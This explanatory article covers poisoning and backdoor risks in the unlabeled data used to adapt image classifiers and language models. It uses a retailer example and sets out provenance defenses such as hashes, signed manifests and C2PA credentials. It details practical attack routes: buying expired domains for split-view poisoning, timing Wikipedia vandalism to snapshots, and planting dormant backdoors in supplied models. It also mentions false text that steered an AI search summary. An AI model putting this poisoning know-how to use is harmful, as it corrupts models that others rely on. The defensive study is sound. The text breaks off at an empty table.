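# The integrity of unlabeled data used to adapt machine-learning models

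## Adapting a model to data without labels

Organizations rarely use a machine-learning model under exactly the conditions in which they trained it, so they often train it further on unlabeled data from the new conditions. Much of this data comes from outside the organization, such as from suppliers, the web, or the product's users. The data has integrity if nobody has added to it or altered it to change what the model learns. When people label data, they at least look at each example and write down an answer. Unlabeled data doesn't get this check, and the model learns from its own predictions or, for language models, from the raw text instead of a person's answers.

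### Why accuracy falls, and why owners go without labels

A classifier learns whatever regularities separate the categories in its training data, and some of those hold only there. *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (Liang, He and Tan, 2023) gives the usual examples of where they fail: a different camera, the streets of another city, another hospital's scanner. Accuracy can drop substantially. Office-Home, a standard test collection, has about 15,500 images of 65 kinds of everyday object in four styles: art, clip art, product shots and real-world photos. In *Do We Really Need to Access the Source Data?*, Liang, Hu and Feng (2020) trained a network on one style and tested it on another, for all twelve pairings. Accuracy averaged 60.2%, and was only 73.2% even for the fairly mild shift from product shots to real-world photos.

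Labeling new data at scale to train a model on it is expensive. The original training data may also be unavailable. In *Closing the Confusion Loop*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) point to medical images, biometrics and financial records, which owners often cannot lawfully share. A trained model is also much easier to transfer than its training data. For one benchmark, Liang, Hu and Feng list 7.9 gigabytes of training images and 173 megabytes for the model. So the person adapting a model often has only the finished model (the *source model*) and unlabeled data from the new conditions (the *target domain*).

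### The kinds of adaptation

The arrangements differ in what data the owner holds and in when the model changes.

| Arrangement | What the owner holds | When the model changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unsupervised domain adaptation | Labeled source data, unlabeled target data | Before release |
| Model adaptation (source-free domain adaptation) | Source model, unlabeled target data | Before release |
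| Semi-supervised learning | A few labeled examples and many unlabeled ones for the same task | During ordinary training |
| Test-time adaptation | Source model, plus the inputs it receives | In service, batch by batch |
| Continued pretraining | Language model, raw text from a new field or period | Before release |

Papers use these names differently. Liang, He and Tan use "test-time adaptation" for a whole family of methods that includes model adaptation, but here it means only updating a model while it is in service. In that setting, data arrive as a stream and the model must make predictions without delay. *Subspace Alignment for Vision-Language Model Test-time Adaptation* (2026) treats this as the hardest of these settings.

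Having labeled source data matters more than the table suggests, because every training step can then include some answers that are known to be right. *Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020) took a model trained on handwritten digits and adapted it at test time to photos of house numbers, without using the labeled digits. The model's error rose from 71.3% to 79.8%. A method that also kept training on the labeled digits reached 38.7%.

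### Entropy minimization and pseudo-labels

A classifier with $K$ categories turns an input into probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_K$ that add up to 1. Their entropy measures how undecided the prediction is:

$$H(p) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log p_k$$

The entropy of a prediction is zero when one category has all the probability and largest, at $\log K$, when all $K$ categories are equally likely. In the Tent experiments on corrupted photographs, predictions with low entropy were more often correct. Entropy minimization relies on this correlation when it adjusts the model to make its predictions on target data more certain.

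A classifier that separates only kettles from mugs might give a photo 0.7 for kettle and 0.3 for mug, a prediction with an entropy of 0.611 (using natural logarithms). A training step that moves the prediction to 0.9 and 0.1 lowers the entropy to 0.325, which is an improvement by this objective.

A *pseudo-label* gets to a similar place more bluntly. The procedure takes the most probable category, $\hat y = \arg\max_k p_k$, and trains on it as though a person had supplied it, with the ordinary loss

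$$L = -\log p_{\hat y}$$

For the same photo, the pseudo-label is "kettle", and raising the predicted probability of "kettle" from 0.7 to 0.9 cuts the loss from 0.357 to 0.105. If the photo actually shows a mug, the same change raises the loss against the true label from 1.204 to 2.303. The owner has no true label, so they see only the decrease in the loss against the pseudo-label.

The two signals do differ on doubtful inputs. Write the two-class prediction as log-odds, $z = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability of the leading category. Entropy minimization then pushes $z$ upward with strength $p(1-p)z$, and a pseudo-label pushes it with strength $1-p$. At $p = 0.7$ these are 0.18 and 0.30, which is not a dramatic gap. At $p = 0.51$ they are 0.01 and 0.49. A pseudo-label on what is nearly a coin flip trains the model almost fifty times as hard, which is a good reason to drop or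 down-weight unsure samples, as many methods do. (It also hints at how an outsider who can nudge borderline photos could steer pseudo-labels.)

Errors can still accumulate after filtering, because a model trained on its own errors will make them more confidently next time. The survey *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (2024) lists this accumulation among the known problems of entropy minimization.

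### SHOT: certain one by one, varied as a whole

There is a cheap way to minimize entropy, which is to call everything a kettle. SHOT, the method that Liang, Hu and Feng introduced, blocks it with a second term. Let $\hat p$ be the average prediction over the whole target set. SHOT minimizes

$$\text{average of } H(p) \;-\; H(\hat p)$$

so each prediction should be certain while the predictions taken together stay spread over the categories. This is information maximization. With two photos, calling both kettles with full certainty gives $0 - 0 = 0$. Calling one a kettle and the other a mug gives $0 - 0.693$, which is lower and therefore better.

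On Office-Home, entropy minimization alone lowered average accuracy from 60.2% to 55.5%, while adding the diversity term raised it to 70.5%. Entropy minimization alone did help on two other collections with fewer categories, so collapse is a risk but not a certainty. The diversity term favors equally common categories, an assumption that seldom holds in real photo collections.

SHOT also uses pseudo-labels. It treats the network as a feature extractor, which turns an image into a list of numbers, and a classifier, which turns those numbers into category probabilities. SHOT freezes the classifier and trains only the extractor. For each category, it computes a center by averaging the features of all target images, weighting each image by its predicted probability for that category. It then labels every image by its nearest center, recomputes the centers from the new labels, and assigns labels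 once more. It repeats this process at every pass through the data.

The label assigned to an image thus depends on the other images in the target set. The full method reached an average accuracy of 71.8%. It raised accuracy from 73.2% to 82.2% when adapting from product shots to real-world photos.

### NRC: agreement between neighbors

Neighborhood Reciprocity Clustering (NRC) uses each image's nearest neighbors instead of category centers. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Exploiting the Intrinsic Neighborhood Structure for Source-free Domain Adaptation*, observed that target images of the same category still tend to be close together in the source model's feature space, even where the source classifier's boundaries are misplaced. On one Office-Home task, about 75% of nearest neighbors had the correct label.

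NRC stores the features and current prediction of every target image. For each image in a batch, it finds the nearest neighbors and trains the model to match their predictions. Neighbors count fully if each image is on the other's list. One-way neighbors and neighbors of neighbors count a tenth as much by default. Another term ties each image to its own current prediction, which limits the influence of a few bad neighbors, and a diversity term like SHOT's guards against collapse. NRC averages 72.2% on Office-Home, about the same as SHOT.

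Both methods tolerate a surprising amount of wrong supervision, which occurs even when nobody has tampered with the data. In *ProCal*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tracked SHOT on the hard step from art to clip art and found that more than 42% of its pseudo-labels were wrong throughout training. The errors can also be concentrated in particular categories. Wang, Feng and colleagues describe one-way confusions, in which a model often takes trucks for buses but rarely buses for trucks. Many wrong pseudo-labels, or a cluster of them in one category, are therefore not in themselves evidence of an attack.

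SHOT and NRC are no longer the most accurate options. *COSMO* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2026) combines the source model with CLIP, a model trained on captioned images, and reaches 86.4% on Office-Home, or 88.4% with a stronger version of CLIP. Much of that accuracy comes from CLIP itself, since the weaker version scores 79.1% without any adaptation. For an owner with everyday photos, unadapted CLIP is probably worth trying first. SHOT and NRC still matter here because attack researchers have used them as targets.

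### Statistics and next words

Some adaptation methods don't need guessed labels. Many image networks contain batch-normalization layers, which take each internal signal, subtract its mean and divide by its standard deviation. The network normally keeps the means and deviations from its training data. If the new photos are all darker, those stored values no longer fit, and every later layer receives numbers in an unfamiliar range. Recomputing the means and deviations on a batch of target images can correct this. *Tent* reports that this step alone reduced error from 40.8% to 17.3% on small photographs with the most severe corruption.

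Estimates from a small batch are unreliable, so *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* (2020) blends the new statistics with the old ones. Tent instead uses only the new statistics and also minimizes the entropy of the model's predictions, updating just the scale and shift that follow each normalization (under 1% of the model's parameters). That brought the error to 14.3%. Tent predicts before it updates, so one batch of inputs affects how the model treats the next, which attackers can exploit in deployed models.

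Language models have a richer source of supervision. In continued pretraining, the model reads a passage and predicts each next token (a word or piece of a word). The loss is $-\log$ of the probability it gave to the token that follows, so a probability of 0.02 gives a loss of 3.9 and a probability of 0.2 gives 1.6. *StatLLaMA* (2026) also describes a variant in which the model fills in words hidden inside a passage. In both cases, the answers come from the text rather than from guesses, so whoever writes the text also determines the answers.

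Borggren, Kunz and Kuhlmann (2026), in *Reading the News*, show that training on news articles can improve a model or make it worse. They began with 21.7 million Swedish articles, removed damaged and near-duplicate ones, and kept 14.6 million, or 8.5 billion tokens. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on a mixture made mostly of these articles raised its score on facts about Sweden from 20.6 to 42.2, where random guessing scores about 0 and a perfect score is 100. A smaller model trained on the news alone got worse at newsroom tasks, with its average score falling from 39.7 to 37.0, probably because it forgot some of what it had learned before. With code, English and general Swedish text mixed in, the score rose to 41.5. Quality can therefore drop after continued pretraining even if nobody has tampered with the data.

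### A retailer's photos, and the vocabulary of poisoning

The following example is invented, and later sections reuse it. A retailer has a classifier that sorts products into 65 categories. It worked well on catalog pictures but does badly on ordinary photos. The catalog pictures are no longer available, so the retailer adapts the classifier with 100,000 unlabeled photos: 60,000 from a contractor, 30,000 from the web and 10,000 from customers. If the categories are equally common within each source, each category has about 1,540 photos, or 1.5% of the set, with about 920 from the contractor, 460 from the web and 150 from customers.

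*Poisoning* means adding or altering training data so that the trained model behaves as an attacker wants. The attacker may simply want to ruin accuracy in one category, or may want to plant a *backdoor*, a subtler change that affects the model's behavior only when the input contains a chosen pattern, called the *trigger*. Suppose the contractor edits a small yellow sticker into 500 of its kettle photos, hoping that the adapted model will call anything with that sticker a kettle. The photos have no labels, so the contractor changes only the images.

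The *poisoning rate* is the share of the training data that the attacker has added or altered. Here it is 0.5%, which is almost a third of all the kettles. Converting a share of one category into a share of the whole dataset requires knowing the category's actual size, because categories vary in size. In the Office-Home attacks in *Protecting Model Adaptation from Trojans in the Unlabeled Data* (Sheng, Liang and colleagues, 2024), the category under attack made up about 2.5% of the target set, well above its share if all categories were the same size.

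The *attack success rate* is the share of attacked inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. If the retailer puts the sticker on 1,000 test photos of other products and the model classifies 800 of them as kettles, the rate is 80%. *Clean accuracy* is accuracy on ordinary inputs without the trigger. Sheng and colleagues point out that a stealthy attacker wants a high attack success rate and unchanged clean accuracy. A retailer that tests its adapted classifier only on ordinary photos could therefore measure a satisfactory 82% accuracy and release a model with a working backdoor.

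## Who can change the target data before it is used

The retailer's contractor could put stickers on kettle photos because it held the files before the retailer did. Whoever runs the website a photo came from, wrote the resizing script, or has the password to the storage server also has access to the files at some point. An owner can list these people before opening any photos and use the list to decide which attacks are worth checking for.

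### Tracing one sample

The easiest way to list who can change the target data is to follow one sample per data source from start to finish.

1. Pick a sample and write down every place it has been, in order. Typical stops are its origin (a person, a camera, a program), the collector, the host that serves the file or the index that points to it, a broker who merges collections, the preprocessing script, storage, and finally the adaptation job.
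2. At each stop, name everyone who can add samples, alter them or remove them. Include people who could cheaply get access, not just those who have it now.
3. Estimate how many samples each of them can reach, in total and within a single category.
4. Note how much time passes between the last moment anyone examined the sample and the moment the job reads it.
5. Name the person who would notice a change, and what they would compare the sample with. If nobody kept an earlier copy, the honest entry is often "nobody".

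Adding, altering and removing data leave different traces. An attacker who adds 500 kettle photos to the retailer's set raises the number of kettles from 1,540 to 2,040, which may show up when the retailer counts the model's predictions. Altering 500 existing photos does not change the number of photos. Removal leaves no file to inspect, but it can still affect the adapted model. SHOT places its category centers by averaging over the whole target set, so a supplier who withholds every steel kettle moves the kettle center toward plastic ones.

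Owners tend to be too optimistic about step 5. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, cite an experiment in which 48 professional annotators inspected data from 16 poisoning attacks. The annotators missed over 86% of the poisoned samples in which the attacker had changed the content but left the label correct. A yellow sticker is easier to see than most of those changes, so having someone scroll through the photos is mainly a check for crude triggers.

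### Contractors, customers and cameras

When one contractor supplies all the photos, the contractor, its staff and its subcontractors can change the data before delivery. They choose the scenes, take the photos and decide which ones to deliver. Nobody else has a copy from before delivery. A signature on the delivery can identify the contractor, but it can't show that the contractor left the photos unaltered. The security researcher Vasilios Mavroudis told Fortune (2025) that companies should treat data pipelines as manufacturers treat supply chains, by checking sources more closely, filtering more heavily and testing more after training. For the retailer, this would mean at least asking who the subcontractors are, and probably buying some of the photos from another supplier for comparison.

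Customers are in nearly the opposite position. Each one controls very little and can't touch anyone else's uploads, but can keep adding more. The real limit is how many accounts one person can open. If the retailer records only "customer upload" as the source, it can't tell 500 people from one person with 500 accounts. (Where a model adapts in service, a customer's input also reaches it almost at once, with no later stop at which to catch it.)

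An outsider can alter data from cameras and other sensors by changing the scene, without touching the files. Suppose a shop films its shelves to collect product images, and a passer-by puts a sticker on a kettle. At one frame a minute, the sticker appears in 1,440 images over the next 24 hours. The camera works properly and the files are authentic, because the tampering happened before the camera recorded the images. To notice the sticker, someone has to compare the shelf with earlier footage or another camera's view.

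### Buying the websites an index points to

More people can change data from the web. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes one way this can happen. Because of storage costs, privacy and copyright, the maintainers of many large image datasets publish only an index of web addresses and captions, and each user downloads the images later. If the owner of a domain stops paying for it, anyone can buy the name and serve any image at the old address. The researchers call this split-view poisoning, because the maintainer saw one image and the downloader gets another.

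They looked up every domain in ten datasets four times during 2022 and counted a domain as expired if every lookup showed that it no longer existed. They then calculated how many images an attacker could control by buying the best-value domains. The table shows some of the datasets.

| Dataset | Released | Images | On expired domains | Controllable for $1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PubFig | 2010 | 60,000 | 6.48% | at least 0.32% |
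| FaceScrub | 2014 | 100,000 | 4.51% | at least 0.61% |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | at least 0.08% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | at least 0.05% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | at least 0.10% |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | at least 0.01% |

An attacker could control at least 0.01% of any of the ten datasets for $60 a year by buying lapsed domains. In LAION-400M, that is about 41,000 images. Older datasets are generally more vulnerable, but new ones are also at risk. On the day COYO-700M was released, an attacker could already control 0.1% of it for $1,000, because collecting it had taken nearly a year and some early domains had lapsed in the meantime.

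This matters only if people still download the images. To check, the researchers bought six expired domains per dataset, answered every request with "not found", and logged who made it. They counted a visitor as downloading a dataset only if it requested at least 90% of the addresses they controlled for that dataset and those addresses made up at least half of its requests to their domains. By this fairly strict count, they could have poisoned more than 800 downloads.

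They also tested whether this access was enough to do damage. On their own copy of LAION-400M, they replaced 1,000 images per target (0.00025% of the dataset), all from domains that together cost at most $1,000, and trained an open version of CLIP on the result. The model put the chosen picture in the wrong category for 60% of the targets. A similar attack on the safety filter of the image generator Stable Diffusion made it flag harmless pictures in 90% of cases. However, each replaced image came with a caption that the attacker couldn't edit but could select, and that caption served as a wrong label. An attacker on uncaptioned data has the same access but needs another way to teach the model the wrong answer.

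Carlini and colleagues searched for domains that had changed both owner and images, and found no sign of a real attack. Among the larger domains in CC-3M, only one matched, and a domain speculator was using it to show advertisements. They found nothing malicious in LAION-400M, although they could check only a sample of its domains by hand. More than 170 million LAION-400M images had changed since the dataset's release, so a changed image is weak evidence of an attack.

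How much this applies to the retailer depends on whether outsiders know its list of addresses. If it took its 30,000 web photos from a public index with the same share of expired domains as COYO-700M, anyone who bought those domains could change about 450 of the photos. If it made its own list and kept it private, an attacker would have to guess which expired domains were worth buying.

### Editing an encyclopedia just before the snapshot

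Other datasets contain the content itself, copied on a schedule. Wikipedia makes a snapshot of its English edition on the 1st and 20th of each month, and many language-model datasets include these snapshots. Volunteers undo most vandalism quickly, but if the copying software reaches a page before they do, the snapshot permanently keeps the vandalized version.

An attacker therefore needs to know when the software will copy a given article, and this turns out to be predictable. Several workers each take a block of articles and go through it in order of ID number, at about the same speed each time. Write $t_0$ for the start of the current run and $t_i$ for the moment it copies article $i$. Then

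$$t_i \approx t_0 + (t_i^{\text{prev}} - t_0^{\text{prev}})$$

If the previous run started at midnight and copied an article at 7:40, and the current run starts at 0:10, the article should be copied at about 7:50. Wikipedia publishes the start times but not the time each article is copied, so Carlini and colleagues inferred the copying times from which edits appeared in the previous snapshot. Allowing for errors in both the inference and the prediction, they estimated that an attacker could place an edit within an hour of the copy on average. About 32% of reversions take longer than an hour.

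The researchers then combined the two estimates for every article, counting an edit as successful only if it came before the earliest plausible copying time and survived past the latest one. The result was 6.5%. This figure is better read as a cautious estimate of the chance that one well-timed edit gets through, because, as the researchers concede, anyone who tried to vandalize 6.5% of Wikipedia would be blocked. An attacker can also retry. In 22 of the 35 other languages they analyzed, the chance was higher than in English, with a median of 8.2% and a maximum of 25.3%. The researchers calculated these figures from public edit histories and made no edits themselves.

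An owner who trains a language model on a narrow field probably faces a higher than average risk of tampered data, because attackers can pick articles that few people watch.

### Checksums and delays, and what they cost

Checksums are an old and simple defense against swapped images. A cryptographic hash function turns a file into a short string, the checksum, and in practice nobody can find a second file with the same checksum. The maintainer publishes each image's checksum along with its address, and the downloader discards any image that doesn't match. This stops split-view poisoning completely if the maintainer is honest and the image was clean when the maintainer computed its checksum.

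Rejecting every image whose checksum has changed also discards a lot of good data. Of the 3.3 million images in CC-3M's original 2018 download, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original checksums. Many websites resize or re-encode their pictures, which changes the checksum. Perceptual hashes tolerate small changes, but an attacker can craft a poisoned image that matches the original's hash.

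Carlini and colleagues suggest two defenses against timed edits. Wikipedia could copy articles in random order over a whole day, so that an attacker has to keep an edit in place much longer. Since vandalism takes an average of 2.5 hours to detect, this would protect about $1 - 2.5/24$, or 90%, of articles. Alternatively, Wikipedia could hold each snapshot back and apply the corrections that trusted moderators make in the meantime. Extending the wait from five minutes to a day would raise the share of vandalism that editors catch from 50% to 90%. Neither defense helps much with pages that nobody watches or edits that look fine to a human reader. General web crawls have no trusted original to compare with and no moderators to make corrections.

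The defenses had been only partly adopted as of the paper's 2024 version. Six datasets, including CC-3M and LAION-400M, had started publishing checksums of their images, and the researchers had added an optional check to img2dataset, the most popular download tool. But three datasets that appeared after the paper's first release had no checksums. LAION-400M's makers left the check optional because many users prefer a more accurate model to a more secure one. Two older face datasets did come with checksums, but only one of the six most popular download scripts for each verified them. Wikimedia researchers acknowledged the problem with the timing of Wikimedia's snapshots, but the paper reports no change to them.

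Without waiting for any of these people, an owner can download the web data once, compute its own checksums and run every later job from the stored copy. This protects against changes made between the first download and training, but not against pages that were already poisoned.

### People who poison crawlers on purpose

Since those measurements, some people have openly set out to feed bad data to AI companies. *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) describes a project launched in January 2026 that gives website owners links to hide in their pages. The links lead crawlers to a practically endless supply of code with deliberate errors. The organizers say they want to damage machine intelligence. At launch, it was unclear whether many sites had joined or whether AI companies were filtering the material out, and no effect on any model has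 been demonstrated.

There is more evidence that the Reddit forum r/PoisonAI, also from January 2026, has had an effect, but on a search engine's summaries rather than on a model's training. In June the AI summary in the search engine DuckDuckGo stated that Donald Trump had died of rabies, a false story that the forum's members had planted. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) presents this as poisoning of language models. In Exame's *Ele criou um fórum no Reddit para sabotar o negócio bilionário* (2026), the security specialist Teddy Ferdinand explains more precisely that the system retrieved false pages and summarized them without checking how reliable they were. This required no retraining, and the story disappears from the summary once the search engine stops retrieving those pages.

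Most of the other evidence also concerns models' answers rather than their training. Krytyka Polityczna's *To głupsze, niż myślisz. Tak manipuluje się twoim chatbotem* describes work by Triedman, Zhang and Shmatikov at Cornell, who found that as few as 13 words in a user's post could steer what AI agents report. Forsal.pl's *Czy można zmanipulować sztuczną inteligencję?* cites an audit by the monitoring company NewsGuard, in which chatbots repeated claims from a Russian disinformation network up to 33% of the time. The chatbots could have picked up those claims through search or training, and the figure doesn't separate the two.

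The control list can now include the names of real parties who want to add false web text. The incidents don't show how much of that text ends up in a training set or what effect it has there. A company that crawls forum posts for continued pretraining should assume that some of them are deliberate fakes.

### When the subjects write the data

In malware, spam and fraud detection, the people who write the samples want the detector to fail. *LFreeDA* (Li and Bertino, 2025), for example, updates a Windows malware detector on new files every month without asking anyone to label them. It keeps the older labeled files, so each update is unsupervised domain adaptation in the sense used earlier.

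The new malware came from the daily feed of MalwareBazaar, a malware-sharing service, between July and December 2024. The feed supplied 1,210 to 1,618 files a month, and at least 35% of the malware families were new compared with the previous month collected. The method turns the bytes of each file into a small grayscale image and trains a network on labeled and unlabeled images together. The network then assigns pseudo-labels, and a file stays in the training set only if the network is at least 95% confident and the file isn't an outlier among those with the same pseudo-label. With the best outlier test, this kept 61% of files and raised the accuracy of the pseudo-labels from 79.8% to 88.2%. A second model, trained on the labeled files and the new files that were kept, averaged 82% accuracy on the following month's files, 7.6 to 12.6 points higher than without an update.

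Li and Bertino do not consider poisoning. They state that their work doesn't focus on adversarial attacks, and the remedy they propose, training on artificially disguised malware, mainly defends against files designed to evade a finished detector. They use "self-poisoning" to mean the spread of a model's own mistakes through its pseudo-labels. They did test disguised malware, but only in the month used for testing, and did not alter the training files.

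Attackers seem to have a lot of control over this pipeline's target data. A malware author writes every byte of a sample and decides how many variants to release. The researchers confirmed that no two files were identical, but a variant that differs by one byte would pass that check. In November 2024, a dozen files would have made up 1% of the month's malware. The harmless files in the experiment came from clean Windows installations, which no attacker had touched, but in a live deployment they would arrive in the same unlabeled stream as the malware. The filter removes files the network is unsure about, which is sensible against honest mistakes, but a malware author with a similar detector could try variants until it confidently classified one as harmless.

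Sometimes the adversary also controls the host. *Short Message Service (SMS) Phishing Attacks and Defenses* (2026), a review of research on scam texts, notes that phishing sites often last less than 24 hours. Security companies may then redirect the address to a safe page, and a crawler that visits late may record that page as the scam. The reviewers also found a few domains with registration dates years after the dataset was compiled. They suspect mixed-up dataset versions rather than tampering, but they advise against using these datasets to study websites.

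### A dishonest supplier of the model

So far the owner has doubted the data and trusted the source model, but the owner could equally trust the data and doubt the model. A dishonest data supplier controls the target images but not the labels or training. A dishonest model supplier controls the source data, its labels and the whole original training run, and does not need to change the target data.

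Ahmed, Al Arafat and colleagues found in *SSDA* (2023) that adaptation on clean data doesn't remove a backdoor that the model supplier planted. They trained a source model on Office-Home's real-world photos, some with a trigger, and adapted it to art images with SHOT. The attack success rate fell only from 100% to 99.59%. Their defense switches off the network channels that can amplify an input the most. During adaptation, it then uses an unmodified copy of the model to restore lost accuracy and penalizes such amplification. This cut the attack success rate to 3.05% and left accuracy on clean images at 74%.

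Sheng, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *AdaptGuard*, avoid using the supplier's weights. They start a new network from publicly available weights and train it to imitate the source model's predictions on the target images, including slightly perturbed versions of them. The owner then adapts this new network. On Office, a smaller collection of workplace objects, the defense raised SHOT's accuracy on images with one kind of trigger from 16.8% to 61.5%, while accuracy on clean images dropped from 88.4% to 85.8%. They also showed that a supplier can attack without planting anything, by using its own copy of an ordinary model to compute one faint pattern that makes the model misclassify most images. The pattern still caused errors after adaptation.

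Both defenses depend on target data that no one has tampered with. This is most obvious in AdaptGuard, where the new network learns the task entirely from target images. Neither team tested a case in which the model supplier and the data supplier are both dishonest, so an owner who distrusts both can't rely on their results.

Testing the model on arrival may not help either. *Dormant Backdoor* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoor that becomes active only when the owner trains the model further. The attacker simulates a few steps of that training on a public dataset, and adjusts the weights and the trigger so that the model behaves normally before the owner's training but the attack works afterward. On five image collections that the attacker hadn't used, the trigger worked less than 1% of the time before training and more than 99% after. The owners in this experiment trained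 with labels, and it is not yet known whether the attack works as well with pseudo-labels.

### The retailer's control table

We assume the retailer made a private list of web addresses, stores all photos on one server, and trained the source model itself. The kettle numbers come from the earlier example.

| Who | What they can do | Reach | Who would notice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contractor, its staff and subcontractors | Add, alter, remove | 60,000 photos, about 920 kettles | Nobody, as no earlier copy exists |
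| Website owners and buyers of expired domains | Alter or remove photos on their own sites | Part of 30,000 photos, about 460 kettles | The retailer, but only for changes after its first download |
| Customers | Add photos, remove their own | 10,000 photos, about 150 kettles, more with extra accounts | Staff who count uploads per account |
| Author of the preprocessing script | Add, alter, remove | All 100,000 photos | A colleague who reruns it on the raw files |
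| Staff with access to storage | Add, alter, remove | All 100,000 photos | Anyone who kept checksums on a different machine |

The table provides the basis for a threat model, a statement of what the attacker can see, change and gain. The attacker to plan for is the contractor. It sees its own photos and the list of categories, and can read the published papers on SHOT and NRC, but it doesn't have the source model. It can change any of its 60,000 photos, but would realistically change about 500, since that is already more than half of its kettle photos. It could gain money if, for instance, a stickered heater were classified as a kettle and so escaped a recall check that the retailer runs only on heaters.

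Outsiders would find the same attack harder. Someone who bought an expired domain would have to control more kettle photos than the web portion contains. A customer would have to upload 500 photos of stickered kettles, and the retailer could catch that by counting, since about 150 kettle photos are normal. The contractor could also open customer accounts, so the retailer shouldn't treat a match between contractor photos and customer photos as independent confirmation.

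In this threat model, the retailer's own staff are honest. That may be reasonable, but the retailer should write it down as an assumption, because someone with full access to the storage server can replace both the photos and any checksums stored beside them.

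## What provenance records can and cannot prove

The contractor may describe the 60,000 photos it delivers as "verified". That could mean that nobody has changed the files since a certain moment, that the files came from the contractor, or that the contractor was honest. Software can check whether files have changed and whose key signed them, but it can't check whether the contractor was honest, which is the retailer's main worry.

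*Provenance* is the record of where data came from and what people have done to it since. To compare the main tools for keeping these records, suppose somebody adds the yellow sticker to one kettle photo. Whether the retailer can find out depends mostly on when they added it.

### Hashes

The checksums that protect against swapped web images are cryptographic hashes, and they work just as well on a contractor's files. SHA-256, a common hash function, works as follows:

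1. It pads the file and splits it into blocks of 64 bytes.
2. It starts from a fixed 256-bit number and mixes the first block into it, then mixes the next block into the result, and so on.
3. The number left after the last block is the hash, usually written as 64 characters.

Adding a sticker to a photo changes some of the file's bytes, and even a one-byte change flips about half the bits of the hash. The hashes of all 100,000 photos take up only 3.2 megabytes, so a copy is easy to keep on another machine.

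A hash shows only whether a file has changed since the hash was computed. If the retailer hashes the kettle photo on arrival and an employee adds the sticker later, the hash will no longer match. But if the contractor added the sticker before delivery, the retailer will have hashed the altered photo, and the hash will still match. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, therefore suggests in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that owners protect a dataset's integrity once they have cleaned it. It makes sense to hash the files on arrival too, so that the owner can later check what the cleaning changed.

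The choice of hash function matters too. People can construct two different files with the same hash under MD5, an older function. A dishonest contractor could therefore show an inspector a clean photo and deliver a stickered one with a matching hash, so the retailer should insist on SHA-256 or something equally strong.

### Signed manifests

A hash doesn't identify the person who computed it. A signed manifest does more:

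1. The contractor lists every file in the delivery with its hash, and adds details such as the date and camera.
2. It hashes the list.
3. It uses a private key, which only the contractor should have, to turn that hash into a signature.
4. The retailer checks the signature with the contractor's public key, recomputes the hash of every file, and checks that no file is missing or extra.

If someone alters the kettle photo on its way to the retailer, its hash won't match the one in the contractor's signed list. If they also edit the list, the signature won't verify. But if the contractor added the sticker before signing, every check passes.

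The retailer needs to get the public key through a reliable channel, such as a meeting or a certificate authority (an organization that vouches for who owns a key). Otherwise an impostor could send its own key with its own photos. A valid signature identifies only the key, so the contractor can sign pictures it copied from the web, and anyone who steals the key can sign as the contractor. The manifest lists only what the contractor delivered, so the retailer cannot tell from it whether the contractor withheld photos of steel kettles.

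### Append-only version logs

A dataset keeps changing after delivery, as the retailer resizes photos, removes duplicates and deletes pictures that customers want back. An append-only log records each change as a new entry and ties it to the previous one:

$$h_n = H(h_{n-1} \,\|\, e_n)$$

Here $e_n$ is the new entry (the file, its old and new hashes, who changed it, when and how), $\|$ joins two pieces of data, and $H$ is the hash function. If someone rewrites entry 40, $h_{40}$ and every value after it change.

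*AI Data Security* (2025), by the US National Security Agency and other US and foreign agencies, recommends a signed log of this kind so that no single party can secretly manipulate the data. The log alone doesn't prevent this, because an administrator who controls all of it, including the signing key, can rewrite entry 40 and recompute everything that follows. The retailer would notice only if someone else had kept an earlier value of $h_n$. To guard against this, it could email the latest value to an outside auditor every week.

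Suppose an employee with ordinary access replaces the kettle photo with a stickered version and logs the change as "cropped". The log now contains a false entry, but also the employee's name and the original's hash. If the retailer still has the original, a colleague can repeat the crop and see that the result differs. The agencies recommend storing every permanently resized or cropped version as a new entry for this purpose. They also recommend checking the database's certificate before each training run and stopping the run if the check fails.

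Data owners sometimes need to delete old material. If the log contains only hashes and descriptions, a retailer, for example, can delete a photo without breaking the chain, but nobody can then repeat the processing of that photo.

### Content credentials

Content credentials can begin earlier, at the moment when the camera takes the picture. An industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), maintains the standard. C2PA's *Content Credentials* describes how this works for a photo:

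1. The camera records statements about the photo, including details of the camera, a thumbnail, and hashes that bind the record to the picture.
2. It lists these statements in a "claim", signs the claim, and embeds the whole record in the image file.
3. Editing software that supports the standard keeps the existing record and adds a new one that describes the edit.
4. A validator later checks the signature, the signer's certificate and the statements, including the hashes.

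If the contractor pastes in the sticker with software that leaves the old record untouched, the hash won't match. If it uses software that supports the standard, the photo passes validation but the record shows an edit, so the retailer has to read the history as well as check that the record is valid. The contractor can also remove the record. Because the standard is optional, a missing record isn't suspicious unless the contract required one. And if the contractor puts a real sticker on a real kettle and photographs it, the record will be valid and show no edits.

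The standard's design principles rule out judging whether provenance data is "good" or "bad". A validator checks only that the record belongs to the file, has the right form and is free from tampering. Trust in the record depends on the signer's identity, and a camera's signature doesn't necessarily identify the photographer. A separate specification, *Identity Assertion*, lets a named person or organization add their own signature.

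C2PA (2025) acknowledges in a white paper that its specifications don't define how they are implemented, so much depends on the companies that build the tools. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) concludes from a detailed technical study that nobody should yet rely on the standard for high-stakes uses such as journalism or legal evidence. For now, the retailer should probably treat a valid credential as mildly reassuring. Credentials may become more useful to owners who train language models, because C2PA lists plain text documents among the file types newly supported in version 2.3 of the standard, *Content Credentials* (2026).

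The table shows whether the retailer could detect the sticker with each tool.

| How the sticker gets into the photo | Hash from arrival | Contractor's signed manifest | Retailer's version log | Content credentials |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
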